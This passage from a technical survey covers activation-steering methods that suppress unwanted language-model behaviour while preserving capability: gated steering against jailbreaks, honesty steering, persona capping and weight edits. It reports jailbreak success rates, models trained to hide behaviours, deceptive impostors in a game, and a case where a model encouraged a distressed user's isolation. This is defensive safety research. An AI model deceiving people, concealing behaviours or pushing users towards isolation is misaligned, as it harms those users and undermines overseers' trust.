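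## Steering only where the unwanted behaviour appears

Directional ablation and clamping a feature to zero largely spare text in which the unwanted behaviour is absent, but adding a vector pushes every input equally. A gate restricts the push to the places that need it. It is a rule or classifier that computes a number g(h) between 0 and 1 from the activation, so that steering becomes

h' = h + g(h)αv

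When g(h) is 0, the activation stays as it was. When g(h) is 1, it receives the full push.

### What a gate saves and what it misses

Suppose that steering every input lowers accuracy by 10 points, and that a gate fires on 3% of harmless inputs. If those inputs are typical, the expected loss is 0.03 × 10, or 0.3 points. If they are all mathematics problems, on which steering lowers accuracy by 40 points, the average loss is 1.2 points. In that case, if mathematics makes up 6% of harmless inputs, the gate fires on half of all mathematics problems and accuracy on them falls by 20 points.

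When the gate misses cases of the unwanted behaviour, steering suppresses less of it. Suppose steering every prompt reduces flattery from 40% of prompts to 8%, a drop of 32 points. A gate that detects 90% of the flattering cases would achieve 90% of that drop, or about 29 points, and leave flattery at about 11%. This assumes that the missed cases are typical. They may be the worst ones, since Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did.

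A gate also allows a larger steering coefficient. If damage grows with the square of the coefficient, doubling it raises the loss from 10 points to 40 on every steered input. With the same 3% false-alarm rate, the expected loss on harmless inputs is 1.2 points, which is still within a three-point limit. But the model loses the full 40 points on inputs that do trigger the behaviour, and accuracy matters there too, since a student whose question prompts flattery still needs the correct answer.

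The engineer chooses a threshold to balance false alarms against misses. If the gate separates inputs with and without the unwanted behaviour with a d' of 4, a threshold midway between their mean scores misclassifies about 2% of each group. Moving the threshold one standard deviation towards the mean for unwanted behaviour cuts false alarms to 0.1% but raises misses to 16%.

### One decision for the whole input

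Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, an early gate of this kind, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses a behaviour vector, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt it should refuse. To build c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which the two groups varied most.

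The gate measures the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto c. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If values above a threshold of 0.5 count as a match, steering switches on and the behaviour vector applies to every later token. In practice, the method also applies tanh to the projection. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether values above or below the threshold count as a match. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat. Engineers can combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or adult content. They can also reverse a condition, for example to refuse everything except legal questions.

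CAST can fail badly on inputs unlike its calibration data. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models of seven to nine billion parameters. All three still answered most of the harmless questions in XSTest but scored zero on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate misclassifying mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

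That cannot be the whole explanation. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B on every prompt with their own refusal vector, it still solved 65% of GSM8K problems. A gate that fires on every prompt does no more damage than the steering it switches on, so CAST's steering must also have harmed mathematics more than theirs did. They were testing CAST as a competitor to their own method, and better settings might have avoided the collapse.

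### A null-space constraint instead of a threshold

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector and the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes a different push for each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δh is meant to be almost zero on harmless prompts and almost equal to a refusal vector r on malicious ones.

The null space of a set of activations makes this possible. It consists of all directions at right angles to every activation in the set. Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Their third number is always zero, so the null space contains (0, 0, 1) and its multiples. If a malicious activation is (2, 1, 4), an engineer can choose Δ so that Δh is r times a quarter of h's third number. Δh is then r for the malicious activation and zero for the harmless ones, which stay unchanged however large λ is.

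With thousands of harmless prompts, hardly any direction is perpendicular to all of their activations. Sheng and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and treat the directions with the smallest extent as the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation along these directions. They then set Δ = MP and fit M by least squares so that MPh is close to r for each malicious prompt's activation h, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting.

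They tested the result with seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks resisted | GSM8K | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0 | 81 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 65 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 80.6 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 84 | 91.2 |
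| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6 | 96 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAST | 67.3 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | r on every prompt | 99.4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CAST | 73.0 | 0 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79 | 79.2 |

AlphaSteer's resistance was one to eight points lower than when every prompt was steered, but it kept nearly all of the accuracy. However, the constraint protects only prompts similar to those in the harmless set. The activations of a new kind of harmless prompt may extend into directions that the familiar ones hardly used, and Δ will then push them towards refusal. The matrix also needs a lot of data, because in a model with 4,096-number activations it has about 16.8 million entries per layer, whereas a linear classifier has 4,097.

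### Scaling the push token by token

A response can be harmless for several sentences and then turn abusive, so some gates work on single tokens. Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, trains one logistic classifier per layer to estimate how likely it is that an activation comes from unwanted text:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

Here θ and b are the weights and constant of a linear probe. The probe's estimate g(h) sets the steering strength, so a token with g(h) = 0.2 is steered at a fifth of full strength. If the probe learns nothing useful, its estimates stay near 0.5 and the method steers every token at about half strength.

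*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as the steering target, and another 32 as a control set, which represents text that steering should leave alone. The control set can be the same as the target set if the target is ordinary safe text. If the target is narrow, such as a stock refusal, the control set has to be separate, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look like a success.

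They varied the strength of three steering methods, with and without the gate, on three small models. At any level of toxicity, the gated versions had higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table compares the lowest toxicity each method reached without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value or raising perplexity by more than 5%.

| Toxic output (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
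|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The gate removed another four or five points of toxicity in the Qwen models but only one in Gemma. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose each setting using the same scores they report, so every result is probably somewhat optimistic. AlphaSteer's weaker results may be due to the small dataset, which suits a simple classifier better than a large matrix. CAST preserved MMLU accuracy in all three models here, so conditional steering does not always reduce mathematics scores to zero.

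In an example that used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content, gating protected an unrelated prompt but did not make the steering less damaging where it applied. Without the gate, steering away from bananas turned a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into a passage about programming. With the gate, the story continued normally, even at twice the steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model with the same gated setting avoided the fruit but produced nonsense about text files.

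*GAPS* (2026) selects which individual numbers within an activation to steer. It first excludes those that carry no reliable information about the concept, then steers each remaining number only when its current value fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one. This lowered Gemma 3's toxicity from 6.52% to 0.48% with the same loss of capability.

The rule in *GAPS* assumes that both concepts are equally likely beforehand, so it triggers too readily where the unwanted concept is rare. Suppose a value is four times as likely in toxic text as in ordinary text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the probability that text with this value is toxic is 80%. If only 1% of the text is toxic, that probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.99), or about 4%.

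### Moving only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (April 2026) proposed two methods that use one classifier for both the steering direction and the gate. They trained a logistic classifier to separate a model's honest responses from its dishonest ones. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that points towards honesty, and its constant gives a boundary m. A token with activation h has the projection ρ = v·h, and the methods leave it unchanged if ρ ≥ m.

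Steering to a target projection moves every other token to the same position s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest responses' projections. Steering to a mirror projection reflects the token across the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, a token two units below the boundary ends up two units above it. A larger α carries it further.

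In the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, the best coefficients for honesty were 36 for the target and 4 for the mirror. Suppose, for example, that the boundary is at 0, honest responses average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and dishonest ones average −2. The target is then at 2 + 36 × 0.25, or 11. Uniform steering with a coefficient of 4 adds four times the gap between the two averages, or 16.

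| Token's projection | Uniform push | Push to target | Push to mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 16 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 16 | 13 | 16 |

Neither gated method changes a token at 0.1. Just across the boundary, the push to the target jumps to 11.1, while the push to the mirror grows gradually from zero. An error in the boundary therefore matters much more for the target method.

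That error was serious on Llama because tokens from neutral prompts, including MMLU questions, lay below or around the honesty boundary, so the target method steered ordinary text that contained no lie. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of the model's own mistakes, and its training didn't determine where a chemistry question would fall. A control set like the one in DSAS addresses this problem.

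The table shows each method's results at its chosen settings. The model received a malicious system prompt with instructions to hide its mistakes or to be cold towards distressed users, and a judge rated its honesty or compassion from 0 to 100.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering (%) | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
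| Uniform push | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target projection | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, the mirror method kept MMLU accuracy within about three points of the original, while the target method lowered it by 16 points, more than uniform steering did. The target probably contributed to this loss because it lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response, far outside the normal range of activations. A less extreme target might have done less damage, even with the same faulty boundary. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target method preserved capability under honesty steering.

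Herbster and colleagues conclude that the selective methods preserve capability better. At these settings, though, the methods that kept more accuracy also restored less of the trait, so none of the three steering methods beats another on both measures for either trait. They chose each setting for the highest trait score that kept the text coherent, without considering MMLU. A fairer test would weaken uniform steering until it also scored 62 for honesty and then compare accuracy. The results favour the gated methods more clearly in long conversations, where all three methods restored honesty but uniform steering produced the most repetition.

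### Restoring honesty with one direction

The same honesty direction, built from 50 scenarios, also worked on kinds of dishonesty it was not designed for. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Llama's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, to 77.1% with uniform steering and to 75.5% with the mirror method.

In the game Among Us, a few impostors have to deceive the other players to win. Steering two impostors towards honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues argue that this reflects honesty rather than poor play, because neither method causes measurable capability loss. That claim about capability is doubtful for the target method, which had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same direction,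 so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence of honesty.

Fine-tuning can also make a model dishonest. AuditBench contains models trained to hide an unusual behaviour, which an AI agent then tries to discover. Agents succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering and in 83% to 91% with steering along the honesty direction. Herbster and colleagues also trained Llama on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method.

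Steering restored honesty much better than general behaviour in that model. The share of misaligned responses had risen from zero to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8%. The direction came from the original model but still worked after the weights had changed, so an engineer may be able to reuse a vector after moderate fine-tuning. The engineer would still need to recheck the gate's boundary, because fine-tuning can also move neutral text across it.

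### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping sets a limit on how far a model can move away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* builds the direction by asking a model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracting the average role-playing activation from the average activation of the model's normal helpful persona. Moving down this axis takes the model towards other characters, some of which readily help with harmful requests. The rule is

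h' = h + max(τ − v·h, 0)v

where v has length 1. If the threshold τ is 5, an activation with a component of 3 moves up to 5, and one with a component of 7 stays where it is. This equals the mirror method with α = 0.5 and the boundary at τ. An activation just below the threshold barely moves, which makes small calibration errors cheap.

The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections across normal and role-playing responses. This is close to the average projection for the normal persona, so capping probably changes many ordinary activations slightly. Capping had to act on several layers at once to be useful. The chosen settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

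The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, which would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. It did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

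The researchers also chose the settings using the same benchmark scores they report, and ranked them by the sum of the changes across benchmarks rather than the worst change on any one. Still, the results are some of the best evidence that a gated intervention can preserve capability, because the four benchmarks include written mathematics and instruction following as well as multiple choice.

### Gates that misfire on new kinds of input

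A threshold that suits the calibration data can be wrong for other data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where Qwen3 32B's normal persona lies along the English Assistant Axis when the model answers in 31 languages. Only English lay above the English threshold, so capping would alter the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, with the largest changes in those with the least text on the web.

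The direction of the axis also changed between languages, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how much the English cap reduces capability in these languages, so the harm is a prediction. An engineer can check for it with little compute by running ordinary prompts in each language and counting how many fall below the threshold.

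Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a problem even in the calibration language. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful prompts that eight models had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request, and five reused its alarming words. For a request to make a pistol fire silently with household tools, a neighbour with the same structure might be a request to make a bicycle run silently with those tools.

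They tested uniform steering and three adaptive methods, including CAST and AlphaSteer, on four of the models. Methods that blocked the harmful variants often refused many of the harmless neighbours too, even when MMLU accuracy hardly changed. An average false-alarm rate can hide this. If such neighbours make up 5% of harmless traffic, and the gate fires on 60% of them and on no other harmless prompts, the average is only 3%.

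One remedy is a second gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar inputs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measures how far the activation at a prompt's last token is from those of the calibration prompts, which came from TruthfulQA, and reduces steering as the distance grows. In one set of results, the gate kept 85% of the steering on TruthfulQA, 31% on TriviaQA, 7% on GSM8K and none on MMLU.

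A gate that only detects the unwanted behaviour may steer unfamiliar inputs by mistake. Requiring inputs to be familiar as well prevents this, but it also leaves unfamiliar inputs unsteered when they do show the behaviour. For example, flattery in an unfamiliar language would go uncorrected. That is acceptable for an irritating habit, but hardly for dangerous medical advice.

### Behaviours with no clear onset

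A token-level gate works best when the behaviour can be detected from individual tokens. This is often not possible for toxicity, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained their classifier on the average activation of each sentence. They had no labels showing which tokens made a sentence toxic, and the start of a toxic sentence may be harmless. The gate therefore has to classify single tokens even though it was trained only on averages.

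Flattery is even harder to detect. "This is a wonderful essay" may be sincere praise or flattery, depending on the essay. A gate can prevent the flattery only if the model's activations reflect this difference before the model writes the sentence.

Steering early can matter more than steering only where the unwanted behaviour appears. When Herbster and colleagues steered all tokens of Llama, including the prompt, the target method raised the honesty score to 77, compared with 42 when they steered only the response. Steering the prompt probably weakened the malicious instruction before the model began to answer. This advantage is lost if a gate turns on steering only after it detects signs of dishonesty in the response.

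Some changes build up over a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* follows simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. In one case, Qwen encouraged a distressed user's growing isolation and promised to be with them forever. With capping, the model responded to the same messages by suggesting contact with other people.

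Deciding whether to steer only once, at the start of such a conversation, would miss the drift. Capping checks every token and corrects only the shortfall, so nobody has to specify when the drift began. Repeated checks are also useful because a single user message can bring the model back or send it further away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis.

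### The cost of building and auditing a gate

Running a gate adds almost no time to generation. Llama 3.3 70B took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with the methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, a difference within measurement noise. Building a gate takes more work, because it needs its own examples, layer and threshold in addition to those of the steering vector.

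More elaborate gates quickly come to need a lot of compute. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, trained a gate that chooses which layers to steer for each question, from none to five of them. Training it took 6,400 steered runs for each behaviour and model. Much of the benefit came from a simple classifier that predicts which answer matches the behaviour, and was wrong on 3.4% of test cases. Using the same classifier only to switch between two fixed sets of layers worked as well as the full gate or better in 19 of 24 comparisons, but finding those two sets by exhaustive search took 155 times as many runs as training the gate. When limited to the same number of runs as the gate, the simpler approach still won every comparison on one model but lost most of them on the other.

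Auditing is the larger task, because a gate makes standard capability tests less informative. If the gate never fires on MMLU, accuracy stays the same however much damage the steering does when active. The engineer therefore also has to measure capability on inputs that trigger the gate. For flattery, this could mean putting mathematics problems into messages that invite praise and checking the answers.

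False alarms need to be counted separately for each kind of input, such as code, mathematics, medical questions and every supported language. If a gate never fires on n harmless inputs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred mathematics problems without a false alarm therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 problems. For 20 kinds of input, that comes to 60,000 prompts. Testing a gate that reads only the prompt takes one short run per prompt, or 20 minutes in total at 50 prompts a second. A token-level gate has to be tested on full responses, where its errors accumulate. If it misfires on one token in a thousand, independently each time, about 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one token steered by mistake.

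## Reducing the damage done by each push

A gate limits which inputs are steered, but it doesn't reduce the damage to the model's capability on those inputs. Several groups have tried to reduce that damage by changing the push itself.

### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, treat these as two separate settings. The norm of an activation h is its length, r = ‖h‖. Its angular score is its cosine similarity with a steering vector v of length 1:

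c = (v·h)/r

An engineer can turn h until this score reaches a target γ, and separately multiply the norm by a factor β:

h' = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)w)

Here w is the part of h at right angles to v, rescaled to length 1. Setting β to 1 gives spherical steering, which rotates the activation without changing its norm.

For v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the norm of h is 5 and the angular score is 3/5, or 0.6. The table shows three ways to raise the score to 0.8.

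| Operation | New activation | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 2.33v | (5.33, 4) | 6.67 |
| Spherical steering | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Spherical steering with β = 1.2 | (4.8, 3.6) | 6 |

All three results point in the same direction. The second number stands for everything unrelated to the behaviour. Addition leaves it at 4, while spherical steering shrinks it to 3.

The case for spherical steering is that an activation's norm carries little information about the behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with linear probes on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as those trained on the full activations, while probes trained on the norm alone did little better than guessing. Direction therefore carried nearly all the information about these concepts, although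 it is not a simple control for intensity, as Hewitt's four-task vector shows.

The norm still affected how much damage steering did. The researchers steered every token at three-quarters of each model's depth. They compared six operations, including plain addition, at equal angular scores rather than drawing a full frontier. They measured steering's effect on the concept, MMLU accuracy and perplexity on Wikipedia text. At a target score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Norm increases cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best value may be higher.

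Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, so forcing a strong concept into the original length crowds out the rest. Rescaling offers another explanation. Llama and Qwen models rescale an activation to a standard length before each part of a layer uses it, so the next part would compute the same output from all three activations in the table. The model would then add that output to a vector of length 5, 6 or 6.67, and the longer the vector, the less its direction would change. If a strong push makes the later layers' output unreliable, the errors would therefore have less effect on a longer activation.

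The choice between adding and rotating matters mainly for very strong pushes. If an activation starts at right angles to v, raising its score to 0.7 by addition takes a push almost as long as the activation and makes the activation 40% longer. At the relative strength of 0.2 that Raj used to compare layers, addition makes such an activation only 2% longer, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

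### Steering three attention heads

The attention part of a layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that the residual stream is a poor place to build a persona vector because it contains the output of every earlier layer. A difference of means taken from the stream picks up much unrelated material from those layers, and steering then amplifies that material.

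They looked for the source of six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, the persona vector changed direction sharply after the attention part of one layer (usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then kept its new direction. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the attention part's total contribution. If three heads contribute (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), the total is (3, 1) and the scores are 7, 2 and 1. The scores add up to the squared length of the total, here 10, so the first head accounts for 70% of it. In each model, three heads stood out across the personas.

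Steering only those heads kept the text more coherent, for a given amount of the trait, than steering the residual stream, a layer's small neural network or the whole attention output. GPT-4.1-mini rated both the trait and the coherence.

Head steering is close to ordinary vector addition. The heads' outputs are summed, so adding a constant vector to three of them adds a single constant vector to the residual stream. An engineer could compute that vector once and add it after the layer's attention part, without modifying individual heads. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from a cleaner vector.

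These frontiers provide little information about knowledge or reasoning. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent, so it could not have distinguished the methods. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably, and scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, declined only after coherence had begun to collapse. The coherence rating also penalises hallucination, so a vector that makes the model hallucinate lowers the rating even if the prose is clear. Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence fell more slowly when they subtracted a vector than when they added it, so head steering may have less damage to prevent when it is used for suppression.

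### Keeping attention on the tokens that matter

Steering can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to. For each token, an attention head computes a query q and compares it with a key kⱼ for every token so far. The score for token j is

sⱼ = (q·kⱼ)/√d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head converts the scores to shares of attention in the same way that a model converts token scores to probabilities. Some methods steer the query instead of the residual stream. Adding αv to q changes each score by α(v·kⱼ)/√d. If every score rises by the same amount, the shares stay the same, but if some rise more than others, attention moves.

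Small changes in attention scores are enough to matter. If a head has one important token at a score of 3 and twenty unimportant ones at 0, the important token receives e³/(e³ + 20), or 50%, of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 relative to the others, its share falls to 27%.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) calls this attention rerouting. On a mixture of mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Query steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the remaining tail tokens, and the effect grew with steering strength. If the focus tokens include the numbers in a mathematics problem, this shift is likely to cause a wrong answer.

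They first tried to prevent all rerouting by removing the main directions of key variation from the steering vector, much as AlphaSteer uses the null space of harmless activations. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation restored performance on capability tests but also eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness. Query steering works by changing attention, so it has no effect if attention stays exactly the same.

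Key-orthogonal projection removes only the components of a steering vector that move attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. Suppose the focus keys are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the tail keys are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The focus and tail keys differ most along the first number, so the method reduces a steering vector of (1, 1) to (0, 1). The reduced vector still raises the attention score of (3, 1) relative to (3, −1), and it raises the score of (0, 1) relative to (0, −1) by the same amount. If the head had attended equally to the two tokens within each group, the total attention on the focus tokens does not change. The method applies this correction only to the heads most prone to harmful rerouting.

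Compared with uncorrected query steering, it reduced the loss of capability by a factor of five to seven and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. For the stricter projection, Luo and colleagues plot a truthfulness score against average performance on ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K, which is a better measure of capability than coherence alone. The calibration examples also came from capability benchmarks, which could make the result look better than it is, but 250 examples recovered much of the lost performance, and examples from a single subject worked about as well as a mixture.

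The correction does not apply directly to contrastive activation addition. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, keys and values at once, so no single term captures its effect on attention.

### Removing shared variation from the vector

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses several concepts at once to separate the intended one from the topic and writing style that a difference of means can also pick up. The method, contrastive covariance steering or CCS, first computes the target concept's displacement δ, which is its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. It then computes a scatter matrix S for each concept, which records how far that concept's activations extend in each direction from the same centre, and forms

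A = S_target − ρ · (average S of the other concepts)

where ρ sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target extends further than the others do. CCS keeps only the part of δ that lies along them.

In a two-number example, the first number carries the concept and the second the topic. The displacement is (2, 1), and the target's activations have a variance of 1 in each number. The other concepts have a scatter of 1 along the first number and 8 along the second. With ρ = 1,

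A = [5 2; 2 2] − [1 0; 0 8] = [4 2; 2 −6]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The leading eigenvector is about (0.98, 0.19), and projecting (2, 1) onto it gives (2.11, 0.41). The topic part was half as large as the concept part and is now about a fifth as large.

The researchers tested this in a real model with ten *AxBench* concepts, using vectors built from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Without the projection, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. With CCS, the score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction, and the similarity was 0.071.

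The main comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four benchmarks, with six steering methods and prompting as baselines. The table gives the results for Gemma. *AxBench* scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | *AxBench* | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
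| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of the other five steering baselines | 85.7 | 0.53 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| CCS, default settings | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Tuned CCS beat every steering baseline on all four benchmarks in all three models, and 23 human raters confirmed the judge's ranking on *AxBench*. Prompting still beat it on *AxBench* in every model. Part of CCS's lead over the other steering methods depends on tuning two extra settings for each concept. With the default settings, CCS scored slightly below the ordinary difference of means on personality in Gemma.

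The frontiers for *AxBench*, personality and emotion plot the concept's effect against response quality. None of the four benchmarks tests mathematics or broad knowledge, and the experiments strengthened concepts instead of suppressing them. Subtracting a vector that contains less information about a topic should disturb that topic less, but this needs a separate test.

### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

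Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which weights to change. Their method edits individual components, which are either attention heads or single neurons. Each component has an output matrix W that turns its internal activation h into something it adds to the residual stream. The edit is

ΔW = λvkᵀ

This is a rank-1 edit, so it can change the component's output along only one direction. To make that the direction of the behaviour, the first factor is set to the steering vector v, scaled to length 1. The second factor, k, determines which inputs trigger the change. Sun and colleagues choose k so that the change is largest where the component already contributes most to the behaviour, which gives k = Wᵀv, also scaled to length 1.

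The last step sets the strength λ. For each component they compute g, the cosine similarity between v and its output for an average input, and then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0)/m

where t is a threshold and m limits the size of the edits. With t = m = 0.1, a component with g = 0.05 gets no edit, one with g = 0.3 gets λ = 2, and one with g = −0.2 gets λ = −1. These signs strengthen the behaviour, and reversing them suppresses it.

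With this choice of k, the edit scales what the component already writes along v. If the component writes nothing along v on some input, the edit adds nothing, so the push adapts to the input without a separate gate. However, the derivation limits only the component's own output, not how later layers process it.

The frontiers plot safety, truthfulness or the length of reasoning against performance on other tasks. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance, their method improves on the strongest steering baseline by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. The edited model also runs on ordinary software, because it needs no changes to its activations during generation. But the engineer can no longer adjust the steering strength for each request by changing one coefficient.

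Each method's developers measured these gains themselves, and their measures of damage range from perplexity to coherence to accuracy on GSM8K. A fivefold reduction in lost accuracy can't be ranked against a 17.2% gain in safety. Developers also run the competing methods themselves and sometimes get very weak results from them. In the Gemma comparison, a rotation method called Angular Steering scored 27.2 on emotion, barely above the unsteered model's 23.2. Ranking the methods requires a common test with equal effort spent on tuning each one.

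### When suppressing a behaviour improves the model

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics by editing its weights without training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

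The edit began with a steering vector, as Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference of the mean activations as the loop direction u. It then chose the 64 neurons in each of two layers that wrote most along u on looping text, and changed each neuron's output vector wⱼ to

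wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u

A neuron that used to add 1 unit of the loop direction now adds −5. If aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, the edit adds this to the residual stream at every token:

−6 [Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)] u

The edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore classify it as a special case of activation steering in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. It also has the same form as an edit from *Steer2Edit*. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that the chosen neurons write 40% to 56% more along u in looping text than in finished answers, so the push is stronger where the model loops.

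The result does not contradict the theories of capability loss, because here the unwanted behaviour was causing most of the errors. An answer counts as correct only if the model finishes it, so

accuracy = P(finishes) × P(correct if finished)

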